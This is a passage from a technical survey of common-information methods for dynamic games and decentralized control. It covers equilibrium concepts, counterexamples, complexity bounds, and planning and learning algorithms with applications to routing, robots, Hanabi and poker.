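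which gives $a = -5/59$ and $b = -9/59$. Here $r_1 = -1/5$ and $r_2 = -1/3$, so this is the only common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium.

### Nash equilibria that the method leaves out

The same game has infinitely many other Nash equilibria. At the second stage, player 2 knows player 1's first reading and action, so it can tell whether player 1 deviated from its expected law. Let $d = U_1^1 - aY_1^1$ be the deviation, and suppose player 2 adds $\lambda d$ to its usual second action. If player 1 follows its law, $d$ is zero and the extra term has no effect. But the term changes the cost of deviating, so a different law becomes player 1's best response. Gupta and colleagues find an equilibrium for every value of $\lambda$ except $-59/22$, with

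$$a = -\frac{10\lambda + 5}{22\lambda + 59}, \qquad b = -\frac{2\lambda + 9}{22\lambda + 59}.$$

| $\lambda$ | $a$ | $b$ | Player 1's expected cost | Player 2's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.085 | −0.153 | 1.846 | 2.138 |
| 1 | −0.185 | −0.136 | 1.876 | 2.079 |
| Limit as $\lambda \to \infty$ | −0.455 | −0.091 | 2.197 | 2.013 |

(The paper's printed costs for $\lambda = 0$, 1.832 and 2.092, omit the cost of the first actions.) With a large $\lambda$, player 2 induces player 1 to do more of the early correction. Player 2's cost is about 0.125 lower than with $\lambda = 0$, and player 1's is about 0.351 higher.

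This works as a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out. After a deviation $d$, the extra term would add $2\lambda^2 d^2$ to player 2's expected cost, so player 2 would do better to ignore the deviation. Markov perfection requires optimal play after every public record, so it excludes all these equilibria except the one with $\lambda = 0$.

If the players shared their readings but not their actions, player 2 could not detect a deviation in this way. Başar proved in 1978 that this version has a unique Nash equilibrium, which has the same laws as the case $\lambda = 0$. Its common belief is not strategy-independent, so a game can have a unique equilibrium without that property. Sharing more data in this game creates additional equilibria, some worse for player 1, whereas in a team it can never raise the optimal cost.

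The method also leaves out some equilibria that contain no empty threats. In the binary game, two public records can lead to the same belief, for instance when the actions differed but the initial state was 0 in one record and 1 in the other. The players could follow a different second-stage equilibrium after each record. Such strategies are not Markov because they depend on more than the belief.

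Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, distinguish two requirements for strategies that use only a summary of each player's information. The first is that an equilibrium in such strategies exists. The second is that these equilibria produce every payoff that equilibria can produce when players use all their information. The linear-Gaussian example meets the first requirement but not the second, since its only Markov perfect equilibrium yields a single pair of costs.

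In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all Nash equilibria have the same expected costs, so the restriction does not change those costs. If the players have identical costs, the method guarantees only a person-by-person optimal pair of strategies, which need not be the best pair for the team.

### Messages from a designer

Player 2's threat changes player 1's incentives, and therefore its behaviour. *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* studies a designer that influences incentives by revealing information. The designer wants the agents to follow particular strategies, such as obeying a recommendation, and sends each agent a private message at each step. The designer and the agents have some common information, and the common belief is strategy-independent.

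The paper requires that, at every time and after every public record, each agent does best by following the strategy the designer prefers for it, provided the other agent does the same. This is close to the condition in a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium. The designer has to choose the probability of sending each message. Because the common belief is strategy-independent, it is fixed before the designer chooses these probabilities, so once the future rewards are known, the agents' incentive conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities. The designer can then work backwards in time, solving a linear program for each public record.

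If the agents care only about their immediate rewards, this procedure finds the designer's best messaging strategy. If they also care about later rewards, the messages that are best for the designer at later stages may weaken the agents' incentives at earlier ones. The procedure may then find a workable strategy that is not the best, or fail to find one even though one exists.

The paper's example has ten drivers who choose between two routes on each of two days and care only about that day's reward. The safe route always has value 1.5. The risky route has value 1.2 or 2.8 with equal probability on the first day, and its value stays the same on the second day with probability 0.9. A driver's reward is the value of the chosen route minus the fraction of drivers on it. A designer recommends a route to each driver and wants to maximise their total reward. Only the designer knows the risky route's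 current value when the drivers choose, but everyone learns it afterwards, along with all the drivers' choices.

On the first day, the designer sends four randomly chosen drivers to the risky route if its value is 1.2 and eight if its value is 2.8. These numbers maximise the total reward, and the drivers have no reason to disobey.

If the risky route's value was 2.8 on the first day, the same plan would fail on the second day. A driver told to take the safe route would still assign probability 0.75 to the higher value, and would expect a reward of 1.6 from the risky route and 1.2 from the safe one. The best plan that the drivers will obey sends nine or all ten of them to the risky route if its value is still 2.8, and usually five if it has fallen to 1.2.

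By the second day, there are 2,048 possible public records, because each of the ten drivers had two choices and the risky route had two possible values. The common belief depends only on the previous day's value, so the designer solves only two linear programs for the second day.

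## Games in which the common belief depends on strategies

If players share their data two steps late, or never share some of the data, the common belief generally depends on the prescriptions they have used. Team members know these prescriptions because they agreed on a strategy in advance, but a player in a game knows only its own and can only conjecture the others'.

### Two beliefs after a hidden deviation

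The argument in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* starts with two virtual players who choose their prescriptions from the common belief alone, $\gamma_t^i = \psi_t^i(\pi_t)$. Player 1 cannot see player 2's prescription, so it updates the belief with the prescription it expects, $\psi_t^2(\pi_t)$.

Suppose player 2 secretly switches to other prescriptions. Player 1 does not notice and continues to compute $\pi_t$, but the correct belief given the public data is now a different one, $\pi_t^*$. Player 2 can compute both beliefs, and its best reply may depend on both, because it needs $\pi_t^*$ to assess the system and $\pi_t$ to predict player 1.

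Suppose the owner of the machine with the unreliable sensor publishes the readings but not the repairs. A customer expects the owner to repair the machine after a reading of 1. The first reading is 1, the owner secretly continues without repairing the machine, and the second reading is also 1. The customer then believes the machine is faulty with probability 0.8, but the correct probability is 0.919.

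The customer places an order whenever its belief in a fault is below 0.85, so it orders now. If the machine is faulty at the next step, the owner must pay the customer 1. A repair costs 0.3. The expected cost is 0.835 if the owner continues and 0.8 if the owner repairs, so the owner should repair. If the correct probability were 0.8, continuing would be cheaper, at 0.74. If the customer's belief were above 0.85, the customer would not order and the owner would have no reason to repair. The owner therefore needs to know both the correct probability and the customer's belief.

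The method for strategy-independent beliefs worked because if one virtual player uses only $\pi_t$, the other loses nothing by doing the same. The owner's best reply shows that this can fail when the belief depends on strategies, so $\pi_t$ can no longer serve as the state of the game.

### Why revealing the prescriptions changes a game

A team can solve its problem as if past prescriptions were visible, because each member can compute them from the agreed strategy. Everyone follows that strategy, so the actions and costs are the same whether the prescriptions are visible or hidden.

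In a game, the two versions differ once a player deviates. A player who sees the prescriptions can respond to the deviation, but one who computes them from the expected strategy cannot. An equilibrium of the game with visible prescriptions therefore may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

Suppose the private bit $X$ is 1 with probability 0.3. Agent 2 gains 1 if it guesses $X$ correctly, and agent 1 gains 1 if agent 2 guesses 1. If agent 2 can see agent 1's prescription, agent 1 does best to always play $U = 1$ when $X = 1$ and to play it with probability 3/7 when $X = 0$. Agent 1 then plays $U = 1$ with probability 0.6, and after seeing it, agent 2 believes $X = 1$ with probability 1/2 and is willing to guess 1.

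If the prescription is hidden and agent 2 assumes that agent 1 still uses it, agent 1 can gain by always playing 1. Agent 2 then always guesses 1, which raises agent 1's expected gain from 0.6 to 1 and lowers agent 2's from 0.7 to 0.3. If the prescription were visible, agent 2 would have seen this change and guessed 0. When it is hidden, agent 2 guesses 0 in every equilibrium, because otherwise agent 1 would choose the action more likely to produce a guess of 1, whatever $X$ is.

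### Equilibria that include a rule for updating beliefs

Ouyang and colleagues make the players' conjecture part of the equilibrium. They build on perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has a strategy for each player and a system of beliefs. After every history, each strategy must be a best reply given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In a common-information-based perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the players choose actions based on their current private states and common beliefs, and the equilibrium specifies how they update those beliefs.

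In the model, each player $i$ observes its own local state $X_t^i$, and all actions are public. The model may also include a public state and public noisy observations of the local states. The local states are independent given the public history. This independence resolves the problem of the two beliefs. If player $i$ deviates, the others may form a false belief about $X_t^i$, but player $i$ knows $X_t^i$, and its belief about the others' states remains correct. It can therefore find a best reply from its local state and the common beliefs. The machine's owner could not do this because it did not know the machine's condition.

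Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos developed a closely related method in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015). Their model has no public state or noisy public observations, which makes the equilibrium condition easier to write. At each time and for each belief $\pi$, the players need prescriptions $\tilde\gamma$ such that, for every player $i$ and local state $x^i$,

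$$\tilde\gamma^i(\cdot \mid x^i) \in \arg\max_{\gamma^i(\cdot \mid x^i)} \mathbb{E}\big[R_t^i(X_t, U_t) + V_{t+1}^i\big(F(\pi, \tilde\gamma, U_t),\, X_{t+1}^i\big) \,\big|\, x^i\big].$$

Here $R_t^i$ is player $i$'s reward, and the other players use $\tilde\gamma$. Player $i$ varies its own action probabilities, but the belief update $F$ still uses the expected prescriptions $\tilde\gamma$, because no other player would see the change. The solution $\tilde\gamma$ appears on both sides, so this is a fixed-point condition. A team's coordinator doesn't need to solve a fixed-point condition, because changing a prescription also changes the update.

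The algorithm first works backwards and solves this condition for every possible belief. It then works forwards from the initial belief, looking up the prescriptions and updating the belief after each public action. It produces only perfect Bayesian equilibria, and it can find all those of the structured form, in which players use only their current local states and the common belief.

### A broadcast game with two conjectures

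Ouyang and colleagues apply their version to two devices that share a channel for two steps. Each device can store one packet, and a new one arrives at each step with probability 0.5. If a device's buffer is still full when a packet arrives, the new packet is lost, with a penalty of 2. If exactly one device sends, its packet gets through and both devices gain 1. If both send, the packets collide and each device keeps its own.

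Let $q$ be the probability that the other device sends at the last step. A device with a packet expects $1 - 2q$ from sending and $q - 1$ from waiting, so it should send if $q$ is below 2/3. In the equilibrium that Ouyang and colleagues use, both devices send if the common belief gives each a probability below 2/3 of having a packet. If this probability is at least 2/3 for only one device, that device sends and the other waits. If it is at least 2/3 for both, they randomise.

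At the first step, the belief about each device is 0.5. Suppose device 1 sends whenever it has a packet. Whether device 2 should send then depends on what device 1 expects it to do. The table gives device 2's total expected payoff over both steps when it has a packet.

| What device 1 expects of device 2 | Belief that device 2 has a packet after silence | Payoff from sending | Payoff from waiting |
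|---|---|---|---|
| It sends if it has a packet | 0.5 | −0.042 | −0.5 |
| It always waits | 0.75 | −0.042 | 0.5 |

Both conjectures are correct in equilibrium. If device 1 expects device 2 to send, silence suggests that device 2's buffer is empty and does not get it the next turn, so device 2 sends. If device 1 expects device 2 to wait, silence leaves the belief at 0.75 and device 2 gets the channel at the next step, so it waits. In both cases, device 1's best response is to send. The fixed-point condition therefore has several solutions at the same belief, and the players must agree on one.

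The example also shows why existence is hard to prove. When the belief about device 1 is 0.5 and the belief about device 2 rises past 2/3, the last-step payoff of device 2 when it has a packet jumps from 0 to 1. A small change in the expected strategy can cause this jump, but the usual fixed-point theorems require payoffs to vary continuously with strategies.

### Beliefs after impossible actions

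Bayes' rule would divide by zero after an action that the expected strategy never produces, so players need another way to form a belief. Ouyang and colleagues use the signalling-free belief, which draws no inference from past actions and treats them as if they had been fixed in advance. After an action that the expected strategy rules out, the players may adopt any belief that assigns zero probability to the states the signalling-free belief excludes, and one simple choice is the signalling-free belief itself.

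*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) restates the structured method's rule, which ignores only an action that had probability zero under the expected strategy and keeps the inferences from earlier actions. Suppose that $X$ is a fair bit that never changes, and that agent 1's first action raised the belief in $X = 1$ from 1/2 to 2/3. Everyone then expects agent 1 to play 1 regardless of $X$, but it plays 0. The structured rule leaves the belief at 2/3, while the signalling-free belief is 1/2. The difference matters because the belief after a deviation affects whether the agent gains by deviating.

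### A game with no belief-based equilibrium

Ouyang and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of their type exists in games where actions do not affect the states and no player's payoff depends on its own private information. In the equilibrium they construct, every player ignores its private information when acting, so the others can infer nothing about that information from its actions. They conjectured that an equilibrium of their type also exists in the general model.

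The conjecture is false. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* contains the first counterexample, and Tang and colleagues later gave a smaller one. Alice sees a number $X_1$, which is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and multiplies it by $-1$ or $+1$ to give $X_2$. Bob sees the multiplier but neither number, and chooses "up" or "down". Bob pays Alice 2 if $X_2 = +1$ and he chose up, 1 if $X_2 = -1$ and he chose down, and nothing otherwise. He also pays her a small bonus, here 0.1, if she multiplied by $+1$.

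This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Whatever $X_1$ is, Alice makes $X_2 = +1$ with probability 1/3. Bob therefore believes that $X_2 = +1$ with probability 1/3 after either multiplier, and he loses 2/3 on average whichever action he chooses. To keep Alice willing to randomise, he has to offset her bonus by choosing up with probability 0.433 after a multiplier of $-1$ and 0.233 after $+1$. A strategy based only on the common belief cannot do this, because the belief is the same after both multipliers.

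If Bob chose up with probability 1/3 both times, Alice would always multiply by $+1$ to collect the bonus. Bob's belief would then be 1/2, so he should always choose down, and the supposed equilibrium would not be one.

The counterexample contradicts Vasal's 2020 theorem that a structured equilibrium always exists, since the game fits the theorem's model. The proof wrongly treats the set of structured strategies as closed under limits. Suppose Alice's strategy makes Bob's two beliefs slightly different, and Bob chooses up with probability 0.433 under one and 0.233 under the other. This pair of strategies is structured because the beliefs differ. If Alice's strategy changes so that the two beliefs converge while Bob's probabilities stay fixed, the limit has equal beliefs but unequal probabilities, so it is not structured.

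Even when a game has belief-based equilibria, it can also have equilibria that are not belief-based. Ouyang and colleagues mention the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can sustain cooperation by punishing past defections. Past actions in that game have no effect on later payoffs, so a strategy that uses only payoff-relevant states and beliefs cannot punish defections.

### Keeping the public record

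The difficulty arises from replacing the public record with a belief. Compressing only the private information is safer. Tang and colleagues study a model with independent local states in which each player remembers the whole public record but only its current local state. A player's earlier local states would not help it predict the other players, so players can forget them without losing any Nash equilibrium payoffs. The same is true of sequential equilibria, which require beliefs to be limits of the beliefs that arise under strategies that give every action positive probability.

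The 2021 paper on games among teams similarly concludes that equilibria always exist if the players compress only their private information, but may not exist if they also compress the common information. However, uncompressed common information grows with time, and the backward recursion over beliefs is no longer available.

Tavafoghi and colleagues extended their method for compressing information in teams to games with strategic agents. The method replaces each agent's private data with a smaller summary that is sufficient for decisions. Tang and colleagues show that when such a summary is combined with a strategy-dependent common belief, an equilibrium may not exist, as in the Alice–Bob game.

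### Bounds for zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, visible prescriptions are useful even though they change the game. Kartik and Nayyar let player 1 minimise and player 2 maximise the expected cost $J$. The upper value is the lowest cost that player 1 can guarantee, and the lower value is the highest cost that player 2 can guarantee:

$$S^u = \inf_{g^1} \sup_{g^2} J(g^1, g^2), \qquad S^l = \sup_{g^2} \inf_{g^1} J(g^1, g^2).$$

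They compare the original game with an expanded one in which both virtual players observe all past prescriptions. If $S_e^l$ and $S_e^u$ are the expanded game's values, then

$$S^l \le S_e^l \le S_e^u \le S^u.$$

To see the last inequality, suppose player 1 uses a strategy that ignores past prescriptions. Then player 2 gains nothing from observing player 1's prescriptions, because it can compute them from that strategy. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at least as good a result in the expanded game as in the original, and may do better with a strategy that uses past prescriptions. The same reasoning for player 2 gives the first inequality.

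In the expanded game, both players know all the prescriptions and can compute the common belief. Its upper value therefore follows from the dynamic program

$$V_t^u(\pi) = \min_{\gamma^1} \max_{\gamma^2} \Big\{ \tilde c_t(\pi, \gamma^1, \gamma^2) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}^u(F_t(\pi, \gamma^1, \gamma^2, Z_{t+1}))\big] \Big\},$$

where $\tilde c_t$ is the expected current cost. Exchanging the minimum and maximum gives the lower value. Both prescriptions inside $F_t$ are the actual ones, so there is no fixed-point condition.

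If the original game has a Nash equilibrium, all four values are equal and the program gives the exact value. In these finite games, such an equilibrium exists whenever both players have perfect recall. The program therefore gives the correct value of 0.717 for the Alice–Bob game, where Alice is the maximiser, even though that game has no belief-based equilibrium.

Without perfect recall, the bounds can be loose. Suppose player 2 chooses a bit, forgets it, and then chooses another while player 1 makes a guess. Player 1 loses 1 if both bits differ from the guess. By guessing at random, player 1 can limit its expected loss to 1/2, which is the upper value. The lower value is 1/4, because player 2 must randomize the two bits independently. In the expanded game, player 1 sees the probability with which player 2 chose its first bit, so both values are 1/4. The program therefore gives the lower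 value exactly but only half the upper value.

Knowing the value is not always enough to find an equilibrium strategy. In the expanded Alice–Bob game, Bob can choose down whenever his belief is 1/3, because he would see any change in Alice's prescription. In the original game, Alice could exploit this rule by always making $X_2 = -1$, which would raise her expected gain from 0.717 to 1.05. Kartik and Nayyar recover an equilibrium strategy for only one player, and only in games where that player knows the state and everything the other player knows. Alice is such a player, and the program gives her correct strategy, which is to make $X_2 = +1$ with probability 1/3.

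### Players who share no data while they act

Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation*, do without a common belief. Their robots have different goals and share their models, control laws and estimators before they start. After that they exchange no measurements, estimates or actions. Each robot $i$ maintains a private estimate $\hat x_t^i$ of the joint state and uses a control law of the form

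$$u_t^i = -\Gamma_t^i \hat x_t^i - \alpha_t^i.$$

To update its estimate, a robot has to predict the others' actions without knowing their estimates. Qiu and colleagues assume that it uses its own estimate in place of theirs. If robot 1 estimates a quantity at 3, robot 2 estimates it at 1, and robot 2's control law is to apply minus half its estimate, robot 1 predicts an action of $-1.5$ when the actual one is $-0.5$. This error enters robot 1's next prediction. The control laws therefore affect the estimation errors, and the separation that holds in the LQG problem with one controller fails.

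The method alternates between two steps. The first fixes the estimators and searches for control laws that satisfy the first-order conditions for a local Nash equilibrium. The second fixes the control laws and chooses each robot's estimator to minimise the variance of the estimation error at each time step. In tests on formation flying, navigation and manipulation, the method reduced the robots' mean cost by up to 40% compared with control laws computed for a game without noise.

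The equilibrium concept is weaker than in the other methods. It ensures only that no robot can gain from a small change to its control law within the affine class, for given estimators. A robot might still gain from a larger change or a nonlinear law. Qiu and colleagues do not guarantee in general that such an equilibrium exists.

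## Computing and learning with common beliefs

If the common belief depends on past prescriptions, a planner working backwards has to prepare for every belief that earlier prescriptions might produce. Suppose two controllers each have one private bit and two actions. They have 16 pairs of prescriptions at each step, so after ten steps a single public record could lead to as many as $16^{10}$ beliefs, about a trillion. If the common belief is strategy-independent, each public record determines a single belief.

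Strategy independence alone does not make planning fast, because the number of possible public records still grows exponentially with time. The algorithms described below also need readings that are informative enough for the controllers to discard old data.

### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they need. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with polynomial memory. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NEXP contains those for which it can do so in exponential time. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

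Planning takes polynomial time when a single controller sees the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that it is PSPACE-hard when the controller does not. For two or more controllers with different information and a fixed final time, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete, a result that Bernstein and coauthors had already published by 2002. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, because P and NEXP are known to differ. Ruling out such an algorithm for a single controller that does not see the state would require a proof that P differs from PSPACE.

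*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the jump from PSPACE to NEXP "the price of the absence of a common belief state". This is slightly misleading, because a coordinator has a common belief in every finite team problem. The difficulty comes from how large this belief and the prescriptions become when the controllers share little information. The problem is PSPACE-hard even if they share everything immediately.

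Some team problems are much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives polynomial-time algorithms for certain teams that must reach a goal. It also shows that letting the controllers communicate does not change the worst-case complexity of any class it studies. This is compatible with the benefit of full sharing, since in the worst case the penalty for communicating may exceed its benefit.

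### Informative readings and short memories

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, make planning for one controller easier by assuming that the sensor is informative. Let $M_t b$ be the distribution of the reading at time $t$ when the state has distribution $b$. The problem is $\gamma$-observable if, for all distributions $b$ and $b'$ and at every time,

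$$\|M_t b - M_t b'\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \|b - b'\|_1,$$

where $\gamma > 0$ and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences. Two clearly different beliefs about the state must therefore predict clearly different readings.

For the machine whose sensor is right with probability 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.6. For example, fault probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 differ by 0.3, and the probabilities of reading 1 are then 0.68 and 0.5 respectively, which differ by 0.18. If the sensor were right with probability 0.6, $\gamma$ would be 0.2.

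A model can fail to be $\gamma$-observable even if every two states produce different distributions of readings. Suppose the sensor is always correct when the machine is faulty or working, but reads 0 or 1 with equal probability when the machine is in a third state, "intermittent". A machine that is certainly intermittent then produces the same distribution of readings as one that is equally likely to be faulty or working, so $\gamma$ is zero. More generally, $\gamma$-observability requires at least as many possible readings as states.

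Informative readings gradually correct a wrong starting belief. Suppose the machine's condition never changes, and two controllers start with fault probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. After three readings of 1, their beliefs are 0.985 and 0.998. Golowich and colleagues prove that, up to a constant multiplying $\gamma^4$, the expected difference between the correct belief and one that started $t$ steps earlier from a uniform distribution is at most

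$$S\,(1-\gamma^4)^t,$$

where $S$ is the number of states. This bound holds for any dynamics and any strategy, but only on average. After some unlikely records, the difference may remain large.

The controller can therefore act almost optimally using only its most recent readings and actions. With two readings and two actions, a window of ten steps has about a million possible contents, whereas a record of 100 steps has about $10^{60}$. If there are $A$ actions, $O$ possible readings and $T$ steps, the algorithm finds a strategy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time

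$$T\,(OA)^{C\log(ST/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. This is quasi-polynomial when $\gamma$ is fixed, because the exponent grows only like a logarithm or a power of one. For comparison, at $n = 1000$ the quasi-polynomial function $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Golowich and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these problems under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

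Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, weaken the condition on the sensor. They require a rule that guesses the state from one reading and is right with probability at least $\rho$ in every state. The machine with the intermittent condition meets this requirement with $\rho = 1/2$. After a reading of 1, for instance, the rule guesses "faulty" or "intermittent" with equal probability. Since random guessing among $S$ states achieves $\rho = 1/S$ with any sensor, the condition helps only if $\rho$ does not shrink as $S$ grows.

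The algorithm tracks how long ago the last correct guess probably occurred, instead of relying on forgetting a wrong starting belief. It takes quasi-polynomial time for fixed $\rho$. An engineer can compute the best $\rho$ for a sensor in polynomial time, whereas computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard. The result covers only a single controller.

### Planning with shared data

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, combine short memories with the common-information approach. Their results for teams and games with finitely many states, actions and readings rest on three assumptions:

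- Information evolves as in the partial-history-sharing model.
- The common belief is strategy-independent.
- The controllers' readings, taken together, are $\gamma$-observable. Each controller's own readings need not be.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard in general when only one of the two conditions, favourable sharing or $\gamma$-observability, holds. If a team shares all its information but the readings are uninformative, it faces an ordinary one-controller problem, which is hard. If the joint readings are informative but nothing is shared, a controller with a poor sensor can face the same problem, even if another controller sees the state perfectly.

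An exact algorithm would have to consider every common record. If all controllers have perfect recall, the number of common records times the number of possible private data is at least $(OA)^{t-1}$ at time $t$, where $O$ and $A$ now count joint readings and joint actions. Liu and Zhang therefore keep only the last $L$ steps of the common record. Under one-step delayed sharing, they compute an approximate belief from a uniform distribution at the start of this window, then use the sensor probabilities to add the current private readings.

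Discarding data normally makes a belief depend on the strategy, as it did when the machine's controller forgot its first reading. Here the strategy affects the correct belief only through the belief at the start of the window. Because informative readings reduce the effect of that starting belief, the approximation is accurate on average when $L$ is proportional to $\gamma^{-4}\log(ST/\varepsilon)$. The planning time is then

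$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log(ST/\varepsilon)}.$$

The same bound holds with full sharing, or when only one of two controllers shares its readings a step late. If at most one controller affects the state, the others may share their readings $d$ steps late, which adds a term proportional to $d$ to the exponent. The time remains quasi-polynomial if $d$ is at most a power of $\log T$.

These bounds can still be very large. The factor $\gamma^{-4}$ is about 7.7 for a binary sensor that is right 80% of the time and 625 for one that is right 60%. The numbers of joint actions and readings also grow exponentially with the number of controllers.

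In zero-sum games, and in teams that only need an equilibrium, the algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. In other games it finds a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through shared random signals. It does so because computing a Nash equilibrium in these games is believed to be hard, even with two players and a single step, while computing a correlated equilibrium takes polynomial time.

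Finding the best strategy for a team is harder. Suppose two controllers get a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. They get 1 if both play 0 or both play 1, but only 1/2 on average if each tosses a coin. An algorithm that improves a strategy gradually can therefore get stuck between good solutions. Liu and Zhang prove that choosing the best prescriptions for one step is NP-hard even for two controllers. They obtain quasi-polynomial planning for teams only with more structure, such as when one controller's private information includes the other's, or when the state, dynamics, readings and rewards split into a separate part for each controller.

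### Learning an unknown model

If the controllers do not know the model, they have to estimate it from trial runs. They could not possibly try every prescription. Liu and Zhang avoid this by separating the prescription from the unknown probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}(p, u, y' \mid \hat c, \gamma_t) = \mathbb{P}(p \mid \hat c)\;\gamma_t(u \mid p)\;\mathbb{P}(y' \mid \hat c, p, u).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the shortened common record, $p$ the private data, $u$ the actions and $y'$ the next readings. The controllers know the prescription $\gamma_t$, so they need to estimate only the other two factors. For a controller with ten private binary readings and two actions, this means 2,048 combinations of private data and action for each $\hat c$, instead of $2^{1024}$ prescriptions.

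The trial runs also have to visit the relevant states often enough, so the algorithm first searches for strategies that explore well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it finds an approximate equilibrium using

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log(STO/(\gamma\varepsilon))}\,\log(1/\delta)$$

trial runs, and the same bound applies to its running time. Learning an approximately optimal team strategy requires the same extra structure as planning one.

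Liu and Zhang tested their learning algorithm on two small benchmarks with three to seven steps. In Dectiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before deciding which door to open. In Boxpushing, two agents move boxes together. With seven steps, the algorithm's reward was 37.72 on Dectiger, compared with $-7.99$ and $-13.92$ for two earlier methods that also use common information. On Boxpushing its reward was 145.35, compared with 138.44 and 132.70. It had the highest reward in nine of the ten comparisons, all but Boxpushing with three steps, where it received 62.78 and one of the earlier methods received 64.22.

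### Learning what to communicate

Liu and colleagues apply these methods to teams that can share more information than a fixed rule provides, but incur a penalty for doing so. They require a quasi-classical structure, $\gamma$-observability and several further conditions. They prove that dropping even one of some of these conditions can make the problem hard, even if the others hold.

| Condition dropped | Resulting difficulty |
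|---|---|
| The fixed sharing rule gives a quasi-classical structure | PSPACE-hard |
| Controllers decide what to communicate from common information alone | NP-hard |
| Nobody records actions that do not affect the state | NP-hard |
| The other controllers' readings distinguish any two distributions of the state | PSPACE-hard |

The PSPACE results apply even to approximate solutions. In the first case, communication may carry such a high penalty that the option to use it helps the team little. In the second, deciding from private data whether to communicate is itself a hard team problem.

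The algorithm splits each time step into a communication step and a control step. It then adds the past actions that the controllers can reconstruct to the common information, which makes the common belief strategy-independent, and applies Liu and Zhang's methods for planning or learning. The guarantees are quasi-polynomial for eight sharing rules. Some of these rules need extra conditions on the dynamics and rewards so that the team can choose its prescriptions efficiently at each step.

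The same approach solves some problems in which the original common belief depends on the strategy. Suppose only controller 1's actions affect the state. Controller 1 publishes its readings immediately and its actions two steps late, while the other controllers publish their readings after a longer delay. The common information lacks controller 1's latest action, so the common belief depends on controller 1's law, but the other controllers can reconstruct that action.

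Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on Dectiger and on Grid3x3, in which two agents try to meet on a grid of nine squares. The agents shared everything one step late and could choose to share more, with a penalty of 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01 per item. They were compared with agents that could share nothing more and agents that shared everything immediately without penalty. The table gives the average reward minus communication penalties over 20 random seeds, for problems with ten steps.

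| Additional sharing | Dectiger | Grid3x3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 per item | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 per item | 3.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 per item | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Everything, free | 3.87 | 0.15 |

Results on Dectiger improved when the penalty for communication was lower. On Grid3x3, however, full sharing did worse than no additional sharing, both here and with eight steps (0.40 compared with 0.52). Additional information that carries no penalty cannot lower a team's optimal reward, so the low figures must come from the learning procedure, which evidently failed to find a good strategy in these cases.

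### Public beliefs in card games

Before these guarantees existed, developers of game-playing systems used common beliefs on much larger problems, though these beliefs were not strategy-independent. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about their cards, and the choice of hint can convey more than its literal content.

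The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) follows the coordinator's method, using a neural network to choose each prescription based on the public belief. All players use the same random seed, so they all know the prescription and can update the belief after each action.

Exact beliefs about whole hands would be too large to compute, so BAD stores a separate distribution for each card and estimates the updates by sampling. This ignores the dependence between cards, and the resulting beliefs may not match any possible joint distribution. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured performance. In two-player Hanabi, BAD scored 24.174 out of 25 on average, about 9 points more than the best learning agents published before it. Its beliefs had 40% less uncertainty about the hands than beliefs based only on the literal content of the hints. These results are for players that all know the same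 policy, and a partner with different conventions would misread the signals.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which plays poker by searching ahead from the current public belief and using a learned value function to evaluate the beliefs it reaches. The earlier poker system DeepStack also used such a value function, but relied on hand-crafted features and expert knowledge to make the space of beliefs manageable. Pluribus, which defeated elite human players in multiplayer poker, searched ahead without a value function for public beliefs.

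Poker players do not know their opponents' strategies, so they cannot be sure their public belief is correct. Kartik and Nayyar's bounds explain why public beliefs can still have well-defined values in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. However, a strategy based on those beliefs may be exploitable, as Bob's was in the Alice–Bob game.
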